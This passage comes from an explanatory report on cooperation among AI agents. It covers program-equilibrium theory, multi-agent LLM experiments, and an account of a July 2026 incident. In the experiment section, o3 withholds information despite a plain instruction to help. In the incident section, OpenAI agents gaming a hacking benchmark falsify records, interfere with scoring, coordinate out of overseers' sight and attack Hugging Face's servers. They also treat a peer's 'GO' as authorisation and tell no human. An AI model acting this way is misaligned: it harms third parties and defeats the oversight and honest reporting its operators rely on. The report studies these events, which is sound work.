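Let that probability be 0.1. When two copies meet, A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's again, and so on. Each run has a one-in-ten chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts 1/0.1 = 10 runs on average. The last run cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so both programs always cooperate and each side gets 3.

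A program that always defects gets 5 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time:

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

The other side would have got 3 by submitting a copy of Oesterheld's program. The side that submitted Oesterheld's program gets 0.9 on average, slightly less than the 1 it would have got with a program that always defects.

Occasional defection doesn't help either. As with tit-for-tat, a defection gains 2 and loses 3 if the other side copies it. Oesterheld's program copies it nine times in ten, so the expected loss of 2.7 exceeds the gain. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain only if the program copies at least two thirds of the time, so the probability of cooperating outright can be at most one third. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

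A smaller probability gives better protection but needs more computation. At 0.01, an unconditional defector gets only 1.04, but the average chain grows to 100 runs. With three players, each run that doesn't stop simulates two other programs, so new runs start faster than old ones end. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the method to more than two players and to players with private information.

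Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this kind respond in the same way to any two programs that behave the same, so a stray comment in the code no longer matters. However, the method fails if a program can tell that it is in a simulation, because it can then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about tests of AI models, which may recognise that they are being tested.

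### Lopsided deals and credible threats

Tennenholtz also proved more generally that any outcome the players' strategies can produce is the result of some program equilibrium, provided it gives each player at least a minimum payoff. This minimum is the lowest payoff the others can hold the player to, whatever that player does. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player facing a defector can always defect too.

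Many of these outcomes are unfair. Suppose both sides submit a program under which B always cooperates, A cooperates only 40 per cent of the time, and each defects if the other has submitted a different program. A gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, and B gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. B has no reason to switch, because any other program would get it at most 1. The same arrangement with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium. If each side submits the program that favours it, the programs don't match, so both defect and get 1. Being able to read each other's code therefore doesn't solve the problem of incompatible demands described in the previous section.

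Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If A's program always defects, no program B submits can make it cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues looked for equilibria among eight programs and found some with full cooperation, some with none and one in between, where both sides cooperated in 11 of 18 encounters. They then simulated populations in which higher-earning programs became more common. Every population they started at random ended in full cooperation. That is encouraging, but the result depends somewhat on which programs are available. When two more were added, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

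Readable code also makes threats more credible. In the earlier example, Bob may doubt that Alice will pay for the hostile advertisements once he has refused to give in. If she leaves the decision to a program that buys them automatically, and Bob can read its code, his doubt disappears.

A 2019 research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, a non-profit organisation, points out that two robots might show each other code for cooperating without either being sure that the code controls the other's actions. Each would have to verify the other's physical machine as well as its code.

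### Neural networks are not readable code

Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why one network can't just read another's weights. First, a network that took all of another's weights as input would have to be enormous, and the other would have to grow in turn to read it. Second, weights are a poor guide to behaviour. Rearranging a network's internal units changes the order of its weights but not what it does, and two networks that behave alike may have completely different weights.

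Tennenholtz's program would still work for exact copies of a model, because comparing two files is easy. For different models, sharing the weights might not be enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that program equilibria add nothing new if each side can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other but acts differently. If neither side chooses its program at random, the only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Revealing information about a system therefore helps only if that information limits what the system can do.

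One way around this is to have language models write ordinary programs that act for them. Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini alternate between writing the two players' programs, each time in response to the other player's code. After each attempt, the model received error messages and a record of the game. In three simple coordination games, the programs reached the best joint result almost at once. In a harder task, where two agents had to pick up food together on a grid, performance varied widely and fell in the later stages. The players' interests coincided in all four tasks, so the experiment tested whether models can coordinate through code, but not whether rivals would cooperate.

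### Language models as authors and readers

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could understand 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84.2 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with gibberish. Newer models would probably do better.

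Imperfect reading can still support cooperation. Suppose A cooperates whenever it predicts that B will, and its prediction is right 88 per cent of the time whatever B does. B gets 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 on average by cooperating and 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 by defecting. B does better by cooperating as long as A is right more than about 71 per cent of the time. But the 239 programs weren't written to fool a language model, and a rival's program might be.

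In the second experiment, pairs of agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the payoffs used here. Each pair went through ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a new program, and the programs played ten rounds. Before writing, an agent could study its opponent's previous program, and its new program could read the opponent's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They repeated the experiment ten times.

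The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not score much higher than those opponents. All three types did best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to the other types. When the researchers modelled which types would spread over time, a population of cooperative agents was stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive agents. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the pure score-maximisers displaced both.

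Much of the cooperation may have come from repeated play and not from reading code, so these results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than they might seem. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with strategies written in plain English. One player can either share a sum equally or keep it all, and a language model reads both players' strategies and decides which that player does. Glass ran nine strategies against each other and themselves, with Claude Opus 4.6 making all 81 decisions. Every strategy played both roles, so one that kept the whole sum risked losing out later.

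The winning strategy shared only with those who would share with it, and scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models made the same decision as the judge in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. There, by contrast, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

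When two copies of the winning strategy met, the rule "share if the other would share with me" was consistent with both copies sharing or both taking. The judge chose sharing without the kind of proof DUPOC needs. Glass acknowledges that this choice reflects the judge's disposition and not a property of the strategy. In practice, each side would probably use its own model to read the other's strategy, and a more suspicious model could choose taking.

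Even the cooperative strategies differed in whom they punished. One took from players that were too generous to exploiters, while another took from players that exploited the generous, so the two took from each other. In simulated populations under strong selection, the first strategy won from about 80 per cent of starting points, and unconditional sharers died out. The second won from the rest, and unconditional sharers survived.

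### Partial transparency and collusion

Most AI agents will know something about each other without seeing the full code. They may know, for example, that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each of their eight programs only a probability for each program it might be facing. They varied how much of the uncertainty this information removed, from none (0) to all of it (1), and how probable a suitable partner had to be before a program cooperated.

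Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs needed to be 80 per cent sure and the information concerned behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. When programs needed to be only 50 per cent sure, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information concerned similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only under complete transparency. The exact figures apply only to these toy programs, but they suggest that agents may need to know rather little about each other to cooperate.

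Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger when AI systems are supposed to check one another. In that setting, a system defects by reporting the other's misconduct, and the two cooperate by both staying silent. A developer who relies on such checks has reason to limit what the systems can learn about each other, but rival systems may need that same information to trust a peace deal.

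## Language model agents in games of sharing and helping

Language models usually interact without being able to read each other's code or prove how the others will behave. Whether they cooperate then depends on their training, their instructions and the rewards available. Since 2024, researchers have studied this by placing several agents in simple games, mostly without telling them to cooperate.

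### A shared lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish from one lake. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch, then sees what the others took and can discuss it with them. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses for good.

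A group can therefore take half of a full lake each month, or 10 tons per agent, without shrinking the stock. If every agent takes 15 tons, the remaining 25 grow back to only 50, which isn't enough for the same catch again. Over a 12-month run, agents that stick to 10 tons get 120 each, while agents that empty the lake in the first month get an average of 20.

The instructions encouraged neither greed nor restraint. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two mathematically identical scenarios, one about sheep on a pasture and the other about factories on a river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the whole year in eight of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4 Turbo in six. Most models never did, and several used up the resource in the first month of every run.

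Much of this happened because the models could not work out a sustainable catch. When the researchers asked them to choose a catch outside the group game, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. A model's score on this test strongly predicted how long its groups lasted.

Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. They call this universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It lengthened survival by four months on average and raised the total catch by 29 tons. But the sentence also gave the agents the exact sustainable amount, which they were bad at working out, so the gain may have come more from having that number than from moral reasoning.

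Discussion also helped the agents cooperate, and overuse among the four most successful models rose by 22 per cent when the researchers removed the monthly discussion. But a newcomer could still disrupt cooperation. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a new agent joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch fell from 66 tons to 35.

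### Gifts to strangers

The agents in GovSim deal with the same neighbours every month. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, asked whether agents would be generous to partners they would never meet again.

In their donor game, 12 copies of a model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, one agent can give units to the other, who receives twice the amount given. Agents swap roles every round, and no pair meets twice, so an agent can benefit from giving only through its reputation. The donor sees what share of its holdings the recipient gave away the last time it was a donor, what share the agent that received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues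 for ten generations. If every agent always gave everything, average holdings would grow from 10 to 30,720 units in a single game.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and GPT-4o became less generous. In the strategies Vallinder and Hughes published, Claude's opening gift rises from 40 per cent of its holdings in the first generation to 62 per cent in the tenth, while GPT-4o's falls from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

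Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent on average in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups that start below some threshold always end in mutual defection, but five runs are too few to locate such a threshold.

The researchers also let donors give up some of their own holdings to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's groups became somewhat richer, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini's groups punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer. When donors saw only one step of the recipient's reputation record, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and no longer emerged among Gemini agents.

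### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Developers have since trained many models to reason at length before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that such models were often worse at cooperating.

In their public-goods game, each of seven agents gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the agents. If all seven contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that contributed it, so each agent gains by keeping its own tokens and sharing in everyone else's.

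In every round, agents also chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward or punish each other. A member could spend one token to raise another member's total by one or lower it by three. The prompts gave the agents no goal.

The four models without special reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average over 15 rounds, and never contributed five or fewer, which the researchers counted as free-riding. People in the earlier experiment on which this one was based contributed 18.3 on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and free-rode 69 per cent of the time, while o1-preview contributed 9.2.

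The models that contributed most also tended to choose the group with sanctions. Llama 3.3 chose it almost every time and o1-mini only 28 per cent of the time. Since the agents chose their own groups, this doesn't show that sanctions caused the higher contributions. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, the opposite of what people did.

However, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, in which the agents free-rode 30 per cent of the time. Still, the gap between o1-mini and the older models may come from some difference in training other than reasoning.

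*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found that reasoning reduced both cooperation and the punishment of free-riders. Reasoning models such as o1 made groups do worse when the other members did not reason explicitly.

By 2026 the difference between models with and without reasoning had largely disappeared in one-shot games, because newer models defected even without reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, with or without reasoning, defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models wrote.

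Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which means defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their baseline therefore shows that models can solve the game and follow instructions, but it provides little evidence of what they would do without a selfish goal.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models. In a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, the reasoning models always cooperated, while the non-reasoning models did not always do so. In the main experiment, reasoning models also responded more strongly to their partner's strategy. One explanation for most of these results is that reasoning makes models follow incentives more closely, which increases cooperation when incentives favor it and reduces it otherwise.

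### When helping costs nothing

That explanation doesn't cover an April 2026 experiment in which no agent could gain by refusing to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in an imaginary company and told each to maximise the company's total revenue and cooperate with the others.

Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces of information. Other agents held most of the pieces, and a public directory showed who had what. On its turn, an agent could ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. An agent earned $10,000 for each finished task it submitted. Sending information cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. A selfish agent would therefore have been indifferent about helping, while an agent that followed its instructions would always have helped.

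The best policy is to ask for everything missing, send whatever others request and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204.

To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece of information for the agents, so they only had to send information and submit tasks. In another, it answered every request truthfully, so they only had to ask and submit. They also tested two remedies, spelling out the best policy in the prompt and paying a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of 204.

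| Model | Unaided | Asking automated | Sending automated | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
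| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95 per cent when the system did the sending, so it could clearly ask for information and submit tasks. It reached only 15 per cent when the system did the asking and o3 had to do the sending. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3. A keyword search found mentions of withholding or leverage in 39 per cent of its private notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining.

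It is doubtful that withholding explains o3-mini's results. Without automated requests, it answered 95 per cent of the requests it received, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. It did much worse when the system made requests automatically, perhaps because there were too many for it to handle. Withholding also only partly explains o3's shortfall. With automated requests, o3 submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it had every piece.

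The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the policy helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 more than the bonus did, and roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Yadav and colleagues present the policy as a way to address incompetence and the bonus as a way to address unwillingness. The policy also tells agents to send what others request, so the results don't clearly separate the two problems.

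A third remedy was to hide the other agents' earnings, public notices and each agent's own earlier notes. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's output from 12 tasks to 25 but cut Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent. Some models may compete less when they can't see how other agents are doing, while other models seem to use that information to coordinate.

The paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less, and o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini. Across all eight models, though, general ability barely correlated with performance (0.16), and eight models are too few to reveal any but a strong correlation. It is more worrying that some agents disregarded a plain instruction to help. Their principal wanted the group to succeed, so this was a failure of alignment as well as cooperation.

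### Changing the rules

The bonus worked by making it profitable to help. Tewolde and colleagues compared four more general ways to do this, while still instructing the agents to maximise their own points.

The first was repeated play with the same partner, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. The second was reputation, where agents changed partners every round but could see each new partner's recent record. The third was a mediator that followed a public plan and made the decision for any agent that delegated to it. Under one such plan, the mediator cooperates if both agents have delegated and defects if only one has, much as Tennenholtz's program does when it compares code.

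The fourth was a contract that moves points between players. It works like the fine described earlier, except that the other player receives the payment. In the same prisoner's dilemma, a payment of 3 points from a defector to a cooperator would make cooperating the best choice whatever the other player did. In the experiment, the models proposed mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

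The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Arrangement | All six models mixed | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32 | not calculated |
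| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

In theory, nearly all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, so the weak effect of reputation is surprising. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. They cooperated more when the expected game was shorter, although they then had less reason to protect their reputations. A fuller record slightly reduced cooperation, whereas it had helped in the donor game. This may be because the donor game let new agents learn from successful strategies.

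Competition between models eliminated the remaining cooperators when nothing rewarded cooperation, but it led to almost complete cooperation when games were repeated or included mediators or contracts. Mediators and contracts are the most effective arrangements, but they need someone to enforce them. The experimenters enforced them automatically, and rival companies or states can't count on such enforcement.

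Training could make agents disposed to cooperate without outside enforcement. Fine-tuning changed how models responded to threats in the surrogate-goal experiment, and other researchers have fine-tuned models towards moral decisions. Tewolde and colleagues object that this approach depends on developers or users choosing to use it. They add that agents which learn independently to maximise their own reward in one-shot dilemmas tend to learn to defect. GovSim, the donor game and CoopEval changed the prompts or the rules but did not train models to cooperate, so their results cannot be used to compare training with contracts or reputation.

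### What a game can show

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that another round of prisoner's dilemma experiments is unlikely to help. Models' training data probably includes discussions of the classic games. Their behaviour also changes with wording that doesn't affect the incentives, and they may act differently when they recognise a test. Many are also poor strategists, so apparent cooperation may just be a failure to recognise that defecting has a higher payoff. Such a model could give false reassurance, because a more competent successor would recognise the advantage of defecting.

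Several of the experiments support this. Models did better in GovSim's lake than on its pasture or river, although the underlying mathematics was identical. Tewolde and colleagues found that models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training text. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story and varied its settings, Llama 3.3 still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. That suggests the two models behave consistently in that game, but we can't infer from it how they would behave at work, where agents have longer tasks and different instructions. Some agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, helped their peers to their own detriment.

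The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying the properties of agents that lead to cooperation or conflict, such as spite, trustworthiness and willingness to punish rule-breakers. It sorts these properties into five categories: an agent's motives, its understanding of itself and others, its communication and commitments, its attitude to norms, and its strategic skill. Researchers would measure each property in many settings and separately study how it affects groups of agents. They would then use full simulations to check predictions.

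This should make it easier to tell unwillingness from incompetence, as Yadav and colleagues tried to do, but experiments would still be hard to interpret. The foundation's example of a property with a known effect is universalisation, and its evidence is the GovSim prompt that also contained the answer. The foundation accepts that researchers might leave out or misdefine an important property. It also warns that current models' tendencies come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, and may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes.

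### Systems trained alone

Trivedi and colleagues think the problem starts with how developers build AI systems. Developers train models on fixed collections of text, then on a fixed measure of what people like, and evaluate them with fixed tests, none of which responds to the model. Once the model is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. The harder it exploits a pattern in their past behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues therefore expect even a superintelligence trained this way to be bad at cooperating.

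Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly capable system might fail to predict how everyone would adapt, because predictions change the behaviour they predict. In financial markets, for example, traders act on a forecast and make it obsolete. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that a system which predicted everything correctly would still be imposing outcomes that people had no chance to contest. This second argument is about legitimacy, so experiments on cooperation could not refute it.

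Trivedi and colleagues dispute the argument that competition will weed out uncooperative systems. They say this happens only when partners can recognise each other, meet repeatedly and punish cheats, and that these conditions often don't hold for AI agents. CoopEval's results fit this well, since competition increased cooperation only under rules that rewarded cooperation.

The claim about capability is easier to test. Trivedi and colleagues write that if scale were enough, failures among interacting agents should decrease as models improve. They cite a study in which language models retaliated and were unforgiving in repeated dilemmas, but Tewolde and colleagues cite another in which earlier models were more forgiving than people.

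Some evidence suggests that language models have improved more slowly at the skills cooperation requires than at ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, tested 41 open models released between 2023 and 2025. Between the first and third generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the accuracy of models with about 8 billion parameters rose from 23 to 64 per cent on ordinary tasks, but only from 44 to 55 per cent on questions about other people's beliefs and emotions. Scores for planning with others barely changed between the first generation and Qwen2.5 in models of similar size. The tests used written questions with correct answers, so they measured the models' ability to cooperate, not their willingness.

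Other results count against the claim. In GovSim, the models that could calculate a sustainable catch kept their groups going longest. In CoopEval, GPT-4o, the oldest model, earned the least under repetition, mediators and contracts. Trivedi and colleagues could reply that the experimenters supplied those rules and that the partners did not learn from the model's behaviour. They propose tests with partners that do learn from it. If models trained in the usual way cooperated well with such partners, and improved with each generation, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

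## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by cooperating agents

The experiments in the previous section were mostly about why language models fail to help each other. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI helped each other far more than the company intended. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

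*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

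### Strangers with the same problem

OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent some software with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

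Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that it could leave messages in a software service that all the agents used, and it posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages, and one of them had reasoned, "We've found other agents!"

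The agents soon worked out how to compute the flag for any task without solving it, and they could have submitted that flag. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Because of their false belief, agents with different tasks shared the aim of fooling a nonexistent scorer. They described an agent that had already seen its flag as "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript.

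Any agent could use what another posted about the scorer, so self-interested agents had reason to free-ride, as o1-mini did in the public-goods game. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding. The agents preferred work that would also help with their own tasks, and a few stuck to those tasks, but most shared what they found and took up whatever job was open. The agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

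### How the agents organised the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

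Most of this work went into replacing the target software with an easier version, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent ran one command and made it appear that it had run another, though the examples the investigators found were small tests. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

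They also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait, VETO to block a plan, or a claim to own a file or job. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not answer. Another agent had a copy, but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write the file. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier emergency and announced a countdown. No agent vetoed the plan, so it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

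The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages, although one agent apparently acted on a signature without checking it. Dafoe and colleagues want AI systems to be good at this kind of commitment and communication, which the agents improvised in five days for a purpose nobody had approved.

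It is less clear how much organising helped the agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated groups of agents found about as many software flaws as independent agents using the same amount of computation. But a lone agent could not have carried out some of the experiments on the board. An agent shuts down once it submits its answer, so it cannot use anything it learns about the scoring after that. In this attack, an agent could arrange for the others to receive that information after its own run had ended.

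### Agents that risked their own tasks

Such experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One agent promised to report back, tried to reset its own system, and sent no further messages. Other agents told the group not to repeat the test.

Recruiters could be insistent. When one volunteer tried to delay by two hours, another agent replied that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the information would "save hundreds". The volunteer reasoned that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that going ahead was fair. It decided to honour its promise, though the investigators could not confirm that it did.

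Many of these sacrifices were smaller than they sound, because an agent that believes the scorer will fail it anyway loses little by giving up. One such agent concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But that agent still had a very large budget, and at first it worried about forfeiting its own chance.

The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer made the opposite choice when its own turn came. It put the chance that its experiment would help at under 5 per cent and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent, so it deleted the experiment minutes before submitting. The agents evidently weighed risks against benefits and differed in how much weight they gave the group.

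### From cheating to attack

The attack on Hugging Face began with the search for clues about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from one of the company's servers. After another agent reproduced the method and shared it, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. New coordinators assigned agents to different parts of the intrusion. OpenAI later established that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

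Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined it, some perhaps only briefly. These agents had already spent hours cheating together, so the figure does not mean that 90 per cent of ordinary AI agents would join an attack if their peers did. Anderson similarly points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

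Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not discover its agents' part in the attack until a week later.

### What the agents thought about peers and rules

The agents generally knew they were breaking the rules. In the transcripts checked on this point, the investigators found no agent that thought the hacking was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

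An agent could also set aside its doubts when a peer told it to go ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

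Some agents refused. One looked at the board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another took part but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. None told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

These findings depend heavily on AI analysis. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, using about $400,000 in computing credits. Sol made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they can't rule out that it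 protected the other agents, particularly since the transcripts might have introduced the idea of collusion into its context. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from a different family.

### Loyalty or task-seeking?

Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had stolen an answer key. After seeing the evidence, she personally judged the incident to be more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which single agents cheated on tests, to a full AI takeover. She stresses the number of agents, their readiness to help peers to their own detriment, and their work on projects that outlasted any one of them. She fears that a similar group could maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company and recruit later, more capable models. The July agents made little effort to hide from humans, but she thinks they could easily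 have hidden if they had been trying to deceive people instead of a scorer.

*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* goes further and claims that the vast majority of the agents explicitly chose loyalty to other AI agents over humans. The transcripts do not support "explicitly", because almost none of the agents considered telling a human, so almost none can have weighed loyalty to humans against loyalty to other agents.

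Another interpretation is that the agents were mainly trying to pass their test. The investigators had Sol tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts, but only 21 as motivated by helping peers and 25 by a direct assignment. Nobody checked the tags in detail, but a gap of 97 to 21 is too large to dismiss easily. OpenAI also presents cheating and persistence on impossible tasks as main drivers of the incident.

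Task-seeking is a better explanation for why agents joined the attack than for why some gave up their own tasks. According to *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, Cotra confirmed in an interview that some agents stayed to help even after solving their tasks legitimately. An agent interested only in its own score would have submitted its answer and stopped.

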